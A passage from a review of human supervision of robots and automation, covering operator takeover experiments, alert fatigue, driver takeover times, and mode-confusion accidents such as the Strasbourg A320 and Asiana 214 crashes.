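| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 objects with operator control and 81 without it. The autonomous runs in the table add up to 79, apparently because the published total includes two objects logged just after time ran out. On either count, most of the difference comes from one pair of runs. An added obstacle had left only a narrow gap, and the autonomous robots failed to explore the area beyond it. The operator, who could only watch, thought that briefly using the joystick or setting a couple of waypoints would have fixed this. On the same course with the other operator, the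 autonomous robots found 14 objects, so luck also affected the result.

Operator control therefore made little difference in most runs and a large difference in one. It also took attention away from the robots' detections. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they were also directing the robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not. However, they always did the run with control first, so they already knew each course when they reviewed detections from the autonomous run, which may explain some of the difference.

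In interviews, one operator described giving the robots hints that they probably didn't need. In a cave run outside the 16 missions, the operators lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy and took over, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. One operator also felt more inclined to intervene when in a bad mood.

The interviews also support the claim that people and robots miss different things. The robots kept exploring minor corners without detecting that they had missed a whole section of the course, which was obvious to the operator. But one operator could discover a robot's motor fault only by checking on it and seeing that it hadn't moved, and wanted an alert. A robot can easily detect a failed motor, but it would have much more difficulty asking for help with an area it has wrongly treated as finished.

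### From novices and navigation to experts and robot arms

The Birmingham participants were mostly male students in their early twenties with experience of video games. In the 2021 experiments, they trained for 20 to 30 minutes and had to pass a driving test before starting. These participants benefited from having a switch, and experts probably would too, because they should be at least as good at judging when to use it. The experts in the search missions used joystick control for only about two minutes in an average run, and mostly directed the robots by setting priorities.

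Training doesn't necessarily prevent unnecessary switching, though. Even after about 100 hours, the two experts said watching the autonomous runs had increased their trust in the robots and made them less likely to intervene. One recommended that new operators watch such runs during training. This is sensible advice, but it is based on the impressions of two people who knew the system well, and nobody tested whether they later intervened less or chose better moments to intervene.

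The Birmingham switching rule would be hard to use for manipulation. A wheeled robot with a map has an expected speed at each moment, but an arm lining up with a handle may hardly move even when it is working correctly. The progress estimates that Li and colleagues made from camera images are a closer equivalent for arms. A mistaken switch can also do more damage in manipulation, because an arm may drop what it is holding, while a mobile robot can often stop.

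Tang and Zhi's (2026) experiments with robot arms give some support to letting software choose when a person takes over. But they compared how useful the takeovers were for training, not how well the person and robot completed the task together. One of the expert operators at Carnegie Mellon, however, was frustrated at having no switch for changing control.

A robot can also alert people and let them decide whether to switch control, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues (2026). An operator can ignore a mistaken alert and keep steering, but has to take control back after a mistaken switch. Alerts don't help if the operator can't respond, so automatic switching makes most sense when the link has failed or nobody is at the controls.

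## Experiments on how people perform while waiting to be asked

A robot that asks for help needs a person who is able to give it. Someone who has had nothing to do for hours may have lost track of the task. A driver may have only a few seconds to take over, and a person who has answered fifty requests in an afternoon may approve the next one without checking it. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, where people supervised automation long before robots had remote helpers.

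### Loss of skill and knowledge

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can make an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the automation and do the rest.

Skill at controlling a process fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of watching, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation.

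Operators remember how a plant works by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned through manual control, and that later generations would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. On manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation has to act on very little information.

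Asking people to watch more carefully isn't a realistic solution. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can.

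Bainbridge recommends that a system stop by itself if stopping is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, because nobody could understand the situation in time. For slower failures, operators can keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

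Deliberately making a system fail more often would keep people alert, but Bainbridge thought it would destroy their trust in the system. A robot fleet could probably avoid this loss of trust by sending its human helpers old cases openly marked as practice.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, though it draws on other people's experiments. It includes an anecdote about a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and concluded that the problems remained, even though technology was faster and more reliable.

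### Loss of situation awareness

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions, and tested how people performed when it failed. After the failure, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving the answer. People's skills can hardly have decayed during one experiment, so they can lose awareness even when they are in practice.

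Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe a broader trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They named it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should make people's work better and easier while the automation functions, but leave them worse off when it fails. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and correlated the ranks with the scores. A correlation of +1 means every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

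| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

In one of the 18 experiments, which used a simulated robot arm, Li, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced awareness.

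The results after a failure varied more than the average suggests. In nine experiments, people had to take over after a breakdown. More automation made them do worse in five of these, made essentially no difference in three and made them do better in one. Ranks also don't show the size of an effect, so a designer can't tell from these figures whether people recovered a second later or a minute later.

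Recovery seemed to suffer most when automation chose the action as well as analysing the situation. Across that boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured recovery, and the same three researchers ran both. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) gives some further support. In that experiment, a computer located and identified a target, and pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they still decided whether to release the weapon than they did under full automation.

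Letting the person keep the choice of action is therefore sensible advice where recovery matters, but the evidence for that particular boundary is thin.

### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale power plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked through procedures manually and with three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. More automation had no measurable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

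Wickens and colleagues argue that to test the trade-off, the support software itself should have stopped or given bad advice. Instead, the valve broke while the software kept working, and software that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one. This is a fair reading of their theory, but the distinction matters less for someone helping a robot. Robots often need help because a box is stuck or an object has slipped, even though their software is working as designed.

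The measure of awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. Because the ratings came at the end, they could also reflect what the crew had worked out after the failure.

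Wickens and colleagues raise three more objections. Operators reported worse out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which fits the trade-off. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the theory. And eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). A reanalysis that added two more scenarios had a calculated statistical power of 94 percent and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. This reasonably answers the concern about sample size, although the power figure depends on how large an effect the researchers hoped to detect. It doesn't address the concern about surprise, because each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and had reason to expect one after the first. Even so, crews varied in whether and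 when they found the remedy.

Tao (2021) found contrary evidence in the same industry. In tests of emergency procedures for nuclear plants, high automation gave good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning have a more general reason for doubt, as they consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. Taken literally, this view would also make it hard to generalise from their own simulator to other plants.

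The plant study is good evidence that a trained crew with procedures to follow can avoid the trade-off. It is much weaker evidence that a lone helper can do so when the software has given bad advice.

### A few seconds to take over

Research on partly automated cars has produced the most data on sudden requests. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They measured takeover time from the request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

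Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a task that required them to look at something. They also took longer if the situation was less urgent, if they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment, or if the request came without sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

The averages varied enormously. In one study, people braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a bright red stop sign. In another, they took 19.8 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. The people with the countdown were not necessarily less able to take over, since they had little reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives averages for the four most common time limits:

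| Time available | Average takeover time | Time left after an average takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 84 metres in 3.04 seconds.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median, because a few slow drivers pulled up the mean. As a rough estimate, if takeover times have this ratio and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, a mean of 3 seconds implies that one driver in 20 needs more than 5.9 seconds. A 7-second time limit, more than twice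 the mean, would still be too short for about one driver in 44.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, even if they are reacting to the alarm and have not checked whether a lorry is close behind. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reports that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better. Designers who ranked warning systems by takeover speed alone could choose one that rushes people into mistakes. Martens and Zhang likewise caution that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Robot operators can also take over badly. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from success than before.

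A remote helper depends on cameras and a communication link, which may be slow, while a person in a car can look out of the window. In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) reviewed eight studies of delay between an operator and a machine, and found that longer delays generally made people less efficient and more prone to errors. Jerky video also made them worse at their tasks. Someone who has to steer a moving vehicle remotely will therefore probably need longer than the driving studies suggest. The problem is less serious if the vehicle has already stopped safely and only needs advice.

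### False alarms and approval by habit

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them carelessly, after receiving too many. It can begin as a reasonable response to alarms that are usually false.

Suppose a robot checks for trouble 1,000 times during a shift and needs help 10 of those times. A sensitive detector catches 9 of the 10 but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 990 checks. The helper gets nearly 60 requests, and only 15 percent are genuine. A stricter detector that catches 7 of the 10 and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks sends about 17 requests, 41 percent of them genuine.

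The sensitive detector finds more problems, but somebody still has to deal with them. As an invented example, suppose the helper responds properly to 95 percent of genuine requests when there are 17 requests in total, but to 60 percent when there are nearly 60. The helper would then deal with 6.7 problems per shift with the stricter detector and 5.4 with the sensitive one. The stricter detector catches 22 percent fewer problems, so whatever the actual response rates, it does better if the sensitive detector's extra requests cut the helper's response rate by more than 22 percent. This comparison leaves out the time wasted on false alarms.

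A related problem is that people can approve plans out of habit when a system can't continue without their approval. Bainbridge describes an old method of keeping operators attentive by making them write readings in a log. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing an "approve" button takes even less thought, so a complete set of approvals is poor evidence that anybody checked the robot's plans.

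A run of good proposals makes this worse by encouraging complacency, where people check automation too little because it has usually been right. They may then accept bad advice, or miss a problem because the software did not raise an alarm. Reducing the number of requests won't necessarily help, since people also have little reason to check on a robot that rarely asks.

Automated help can also cause problems for people who check it carefully. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer's help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A supervisor who properly examines every action a robot proposes could likewise end up doing much of the robot's job as well as their own.

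Requests also interrupt the person's other tasks. Prewett and colleagues organise their review around multiple resource theory, which predicts that two tasks interfere most when they use the same sense or the same kind of thinking. A spoken request should therefore be less disruptive than a written one to someone watching a camera feed. A text alert may disturb someone talking to a colleague, because both involve language. The theory fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers took over faster with sound and vibration, since a driver's eyes are usually busy.

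Choosing better moments to ask can also help people perform their second task, as it did for those who played a card game while supervising robots with ThriftyDAgger.

### What simulators and student volunteers can't show

Almost all the driving studies used simulators, where drivers are in no physical danger from a crash. Takeover times also tend to be shorter, and crashes fewer, in simple simulators and in experiments without a second task. Takeover times from such experiments are therefore probably shorter than those of a driver reading messages on a real motorway.

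Experimenters usually stage several failures in one session, because waiting for rare ones would be impractical. People often miss an automated system's first failure and get better at noticing later ones, but someone supervising a reliable robot might wait months for the first. A short session also can't reproduce the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and a student who has just learned a task has no long-practiced skill to lose.

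Students took part in all but four of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. The trade-off did not appear to depend on participants' experience, but only three of the experiments used experts, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Giving novices and experts comparable tasks is one way to check. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

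Even the students received some training for their task. Pak (2026) argues in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that research on the trade-off has covered only trained operators working in narrow domains. It is an open question whether the trade-off is stronger, weaker or different among untrained users of generative AI, and the same question applies to people who use household robots without training.

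### Whether there is a best rate of requests

To find the best rate, an experiment would have to run the same task with request rates ranging from so low that people neglect the robot to so high that they can't answer well. The closest robot experiments cover only part of this range or change something else at the same time.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the Spot robot explored more with an alert about every 56 seconds than with one about every 35 seconds or with none. But the less frequent alerts came from the learned rule, whose alerts were also better timed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from asking less often. Even the highest rate may not have overloaded people, since the robot explored at least as much with it as without alerts.

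Crandall and Cummings came closer to showing overload, since people with larger teams lost more robots. But adding robots gave people more to keep track of as well as more demands on their attention, so the result does not establish how often any one robot should make requests.

A cleaner experiment would keep the number of robots and the failure detector the same and change only the detector's threshold. Researchers would need to count both unreported failures and requests that people answered badly. Testing very low request rates would take a lot of participants' time. If a robot asked for help once per eight-hour shift, collecting 30 requests from each of 20 people would take 600 shifts.

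## Accident investigations and experiments on confusion over who is in control

Even someone who is rested, well practised and quick to respond can do the wrong thing if they are mistaken about who is in control. In mode confusion, a person is mistaken about which control state the machine is in. For example, someone who thinks the storeroom robot's arm is under manual control may reach past it to free a snagged cable and be hit when it moves.

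It can also happen that nobody is in control, because the person thinks the machine is flying when it has already handed over control. *Airbus A320-111*, an accident history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami accidentally disconnected the autopilot in 1972 while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades without any of them noticing.

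Operators and software can also act at the same time, as in a University of Birmingham experiment where they kept taking control back from each other.

These failures can overlap, since the Eastern crew were also wrong about the autopilot's mode, but they need different remedies. A clearer display may correct a misreading. To prevent a period when nobody is in control, one party has to keep control until the other accepts it. If both might act at once, the machine needs a rule about whose command takes priority.

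### Modes that change without a command

The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* in *Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents in complex systems, treats mode errors as a joint breakdown between person and machine. They occur only when the person has lost track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

Sarter and Woods (1993) explained why keeping track of the active mode got harder as cockpits became more automated. If a machine changes mode only when someone commands it to, people can keep track by remembering what they last did. An airliner's mode can also change because the aircraft has reached a set altitude, a protection system has activated, the other pilot has pressed something, or an input made for another reason has had a side effect. To keep up, a pilot has to know the rules for all these changes and notice when their conditions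 are met.

The typical mistake on a simple machine is pressing the wrong thing, but on a highly automated one, people may instead fail to step in because they haven't noticed that the machine is doing something they didn't intend.

The same problem can arise with robots. If a robot switches to its onboard autonomy when the communication link slows, as Contreras and colleagues suggest, its operator can lose manual control without touching anything.

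### Strasbourg: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of them died. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed means losing about 800 feet a minute. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the aircraft had descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

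The autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, where 3.3 degrees down appeared as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet a minute down as "-33". The window also showed the mode, but in letters about a third the size of the numerals. A separate button, some distance from the knob, switched between the two modes. A pilot could therefore set a number and start the descent in the wrong mode.

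The main flight display also named the active mode and drew a box around the name for ten seconds after a change. A pilot had to look almost directly at the text to read it. The display didn't show the chosen rate or angle. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) criticises small text labels of this kind, which pilots have to look at directly and decode with some thought. A crew who already misunderstand what the autopilot is doing may see no reason to make that effort.

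The investigators considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either failed to change the mode or set the wrong value, and thought a fault in the control panel very unlikely. The pilots therefore probably believed they had ordered a gentle descent. The investigators could not be certain, partly because no recorder stored what the cockpit displays had shown.

The descent lasted about a minute, and the crew had other signs that it was too steep. The nose was unusually low, the speed was rising, and the vertical speed reading should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, so he had probably noticed the speed, but he didn't correct the descent. Radar guidance had left the aircraft to one side of the approach track, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it.

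The commission gave several reasons why the crew didn't notice, including poor communication, few cross-checks, a late change of plan and displays that gave weak warnings. It could not show that the design of the controls had caused the accident. The pilots were also new to the aircraft type, with 162 and 61 hours on it.

### San Francisco: a throttle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. This account follows *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

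The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, but this put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed.

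The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, according to an investigator's article in HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aviation news outlet AIN (2014) reported that they had set a landing speed of 137 knots, but the aircraft had slowed to 103 knots three seconds before it hit the wall. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot flying later told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained speed.

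The Strasbourg crew had probably lost track of a setting, whereas the Asiana pilot was wrong about the rules that linked one setting to another. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes a link that few people would guess, in which switches for displaying guidance also affect engine power. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots. The crew loosely followed an informal airline practice of turning both off and then one back on, but the two switches were never off together.

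HOLD also shows how preventing one failure can cause another. It keeps the autothrottle from moving the thrust levers against the pilot's hand, but in this case it left neither the autothrottle nor the crew controlling the speed.

The NTSB's probable cause included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, along with the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB also named the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor.

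Asiana and Boeing disagreed about which of these mattered most. According to KQED, Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. Boeing emphasised the crew's departures from procedure. FlightGlobal's report supports Asiana on the design, because other Boeing 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the same systems. But mode confusion explains only why the speed began to fall. The airspeed was displayed throughout. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

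### San Antonio: a correct mode and a wrong expectation

In a fatal 2024 crash in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The car was in BlueCruise, a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) explains that such systems steer and control speed but leave the driver to watch for hazards.

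CNN (2026) reported that neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicle. The NTSB concluded, as quoted by Collision Repair Mag, that the driver had been distracted, probably by the car's navigation system, because the driver relied too much on the automation. Ford's driver-monitoring system was supposed to detect inattention, but it did not detect glances away from the road.

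The driver's mistake was to expect too much of BlueCruise. The published findings don't suggest that the driver was wrong about whether it was on. An accurate "hands-free" label would not have corrected that expectation, so a mode display alone is a poor remedy here. The same investigation covered a similar crash in Philadelphia, but that case is harder to interpret because the NTSB found that the driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 miles an hour over the limit.

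### Searching for confusion before anyone uses the machine

Asaf Degani and John Rushby were among the researchers who developed ways to find mode confusion in a design. In these methods, an analyst draws one state diagram of the machine and another of how the user thinks it works. Each diagram shows the possible modes and the inputs that lead from one to another. The analyst then looks for any sequence of inputs after which the two diagrams show different modes.

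Suppose a robot arm has one button that switches between autonomous and manual control. The arm also returns to autonomous motion after ten seconds without input, and nobody has told the operator.

| Input | What the arm does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Button, in autonomous mode | Switches to manual | Switches to manual |
| Button, in manual mode | Switches to autonomous | Switches to autonomous |
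| Joystick, in manual mode | Moves and restarts the ten-second count | Moves |
| Joystick, in autonomous mode | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ten idle seconds, in manual mode | Switches to autonomous | Stays in manual |

A search of this design can count each idle second as an input. The machine then has 11 states: one autonomous state and ten manual states, one for each count of idle seconds from zero to nine. The operator's model has only two states, autonomous and manual, so there are 22 combinations.

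The search starts with the machine and the operator's model of it both in autonomous mode. One press of the button switches both to manual. After ten idle seconds, the machine returns to autonomous mode while the operator's model stays in manual. This is the shortest route to a disagreement between the two, and it can easily happen in practice when the operator takes control, stops the arm and leans in to look at something.

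If the operator then presses the button to hand control back, the machine switches to manual but the operator believes it is autonomous, so the arm stands still for no apparent reason. If the operator waits, the timer runs out after ten seconds and the arm starts moving, which makes the operator's belief correct again by accident. All 22 combinations can occur, and in 11 of them the operator is wrong about the machine's mode.

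Replacing the single button with separate "take control" and "give control" buttons leaves only the disagreement that follows the ten idle seconds. Pressing either button ends it, because each button always selects its own mode. The designer can remove this last disagreement by dropping the timer or requiring the operator to confirm before the arm moves. Either way, if the operator neglects the arm by walking off, it will stay idle.

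Real machines have far too many combinations to check by hand, so analysts explore them with a program called a model checker. In a simplified model of the Asiana aircraft, the search would need only three inputs to reach a mismatch: selecting flight level change, disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the levers to idle. The machine would then be in HOLD, but in the pilot's model it would still be controlling speed.

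But the search would find this only if the analyst had started with the pilot's actual beliefs. If designers instead write down how they hope people will understand the machine, they may find no disagreement. Interviews with pilots or trainees would be a better starting point, though people may understand the machine differently from one another.

The Strasbourg crew may also have made a slip, knowing how the two descent modes worked but forgetting to press the button. An analyst can include slips by letting the user's model change while the machine's stays the same, but then almost any design can produce a disagreement in one step. A more useful question is how soon the displays would reveal the slip, though a state diagram can't show whether anyone would be looking at them.

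### When the operator's body doesn't match the robot's

Even if everyone knows who is in control, a hand-over can make the robot move suddenly. Many humanoid robots copy the movements of an operator who wears motion-capture equipment. Suppose the robot's elbow is bent at 30 degrees and the operator's at 90 when the operator takes over. If the robot copies the operator directly, its forearm will immediately swing through 60 degrees, perhaps into the object it was about to pick up. A joystick that springs back to its centre avoids this problem, because the centre position means "don't move" whatever the robot's pose.

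To deal with the mismatch, the operator can copy the robot's pose before taking over, which takes time. Alternatively, the software can limit the robot's speed. At 30 degrees a second, the elbow takes two seconds to catch up. The swing is gentler, but the arm still passes through the same space and doesn't match the operator's position until it catches up. The robot can also copy only changes in the operator's position. Its elbow then doesn't swing, but the operator has to work with an arm that stays 60 degrees out of line with their own.

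*ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, combines the first two methods. Its software controls a humanoid's body and dexterous hands through 50 numbers at a time. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses it at signs of failure. A second person sees the robot's state through a virtual-reality headset and matches its pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to that person, and a filter smooths out any remaining mismatch.

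Even with these precautions, skilled operators were often unsteady at first. They hesitated, pulled the hand back or kept working from a position close to failure. The paper calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. It attributes the difficulty to the complexity of the robot's body, imperfect translation of human movement, joint limits and the operator's lack of touch. The robot was also usually near failure when the person took over, a situation that would be difficult to handle even with perfect controls.

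These awkward starts affected what the robot learned. When it was trained to imitate the takeovers with HG-DAgger, a method Kelly and colleagues had developed for cars, it did worse at both test tasks than a version trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. *ROVE*'s method learns to estimate which actions lead to progress and gives those more weight. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

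These results are further evidence that a person's first actions after a takeover are poor examples to copy, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found with a simulated arm. They are weaker evidence for the hand-over procedure itself, because every takeover used the pause, the matching and the filter, so we can't tell how much each helped. The researchers cut the pauses out of the recordings before training, but in practical use the pauses would add to the takeover time, and they are possible only if the robot can stop safely mid-task.

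### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for a gap in control is explicit acknowledgement, where the person receiving control must confirm it. Air Inter used a spoken version in its cockpits, requiring the pilot who wasn't flying to call out every change of autopilot mode. In the last part of the Strasbourg flight, the co-pilot should have made six of these calls but made none. The co-pilot was busy with the flaps when the captain started the descent, but the crew had also missed calls when they had little to do. The commission noted that repetitive short flights can turn such calls into empty routine. The Asiana pilot didn't call out "flight level change" either, and the other pilot, who was probably attending to the flaps, missed the new mode.

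In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce these call-outs and to include more manual flying in training and on normal flights. Call-outs take little effort, but they depend on the same busy people whose attention has already lapsed. Software can enforce acknowledgement more reliably by keeping control until the person presses a button. This slows the hand-over, and people may press the button out of habit. The machine must also be able to keep going or stop safely while it waits, so this method won't work when the machine is handing over because it can no longer cope.

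A small change to a mode display can remove a particular ambiguity. After the Strasbourg accident, Airbus changed its display to show vertical speed in full, so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300" and no longer resembles "-3.3". Adding more information to displays in general is less clearly helpful. The Strasbourg commission worried that the many colours on small cockpit screens made the warning colours less effective. It also acknowledged that its judgements about display design were subjective, and it didn't test its proposals on pilots.

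Software can avoid an abrupt change of control by transferring it gradually, for example by shifting the weight from the person's commands to the robot's over two seconds. But the person and the robot are then acting at the same time, and the average of two sensible commands can be a bad one, as with Trautman's blending. Stricter thresholds for returning control to a robot, like Tang and Zhi's, prevent rapid switching but keep the person at the controls for longer.

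The remedy with the best record is the ground proximity warning system, which doesn't require anyone to know the mode. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, whatever the reason. According to the FAA, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground in the five years before 1975, when the system became mandatory for large airliners. From 1979 to 1989, there were three in total. Other safety improvements may have contributed, but the fall is large and began as airlines installed the equipment.

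Air Inter had decided against the system because early versions gave too many false alarms on its routes. The Strasbourg commission calculated that an alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact, and thought it highly likely that the crew would have reacted. A similar safeguard could stop a robot arm, in any mode, whenever a person comes within reach. False alarms would interrupt the work, and the safeguard would not prevent errors that hurt nobody, such as packing the wrong part.

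### What accident reports miss

Accident investigators study cases in which confusion ended badly, so they seldom learn how often people get confused and notice in time. If one flight in a million crashes because of mode confusion, the design might confuse one crew in a million, with no crew recovering, or one crew in a hundred, with nearly all recovering. The accident record would look the same, but designers would need to improve recovery in the first case and prevent confusion in the second.

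In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty altitude reading put its autothrottle into a mode that cut the engines to idle. According to Code7700, a website written by a pilot, the same thing had happened on two flights of the same aircraft in the previous 48 hours. Both crews saw the mode on the display and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely, but the same display did not prompt the crew that crashed to act in time.

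The Strasbourg commission looked for such cases and found that errors with the descent modes were common in A320 training. They also seemed frequent enough in normal service to matter, although few pilots reported them. Pilots had good reason not to, because French rules at the time didn't guarantee confidentiality to those who reported their own mistakes. One airline routinely analyzed its flight recorders and had detailed information, but kept it within the company.

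Investigators also find it hard to establish afterwards what a person believed. In June 2026, a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour, crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McClenagan (2026) notes in *Preliminary NTSB findings* that these findings are preliminary. The driver may have believed that the software was still controlling the speed, pressed the wrong pedal, or given an account that shifted the blame. Vehicle data can show what he pressed, but not which of these explanations is true.

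Robots can provide better evidence because their software can continuously record the mode, the operator's inputs and what is on the screen. The Strasbourg commission wanted investigators to have something similar and suggested studying video recording in cockpits. With the robot arm in the earlier example, researchers could count how often operators move the joystick in autonomous mode, when the joystick has no effect. Some of these movements would be accidental, but many would probably come from people who thought they had control. The count would miss people who wrongly believe the machine has control, since they leave the joystick alone.

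## Records and failures of robot fleets with remote helpers

Thousands of robotaxis, driverless trucks and delivery robots now work with a person on call in a distant office. Their records can show things that experiments can't, because the helpers work whole shifts and the robots encounter many rare events. But the companies own nearly all of these records and choose which parts to publish.

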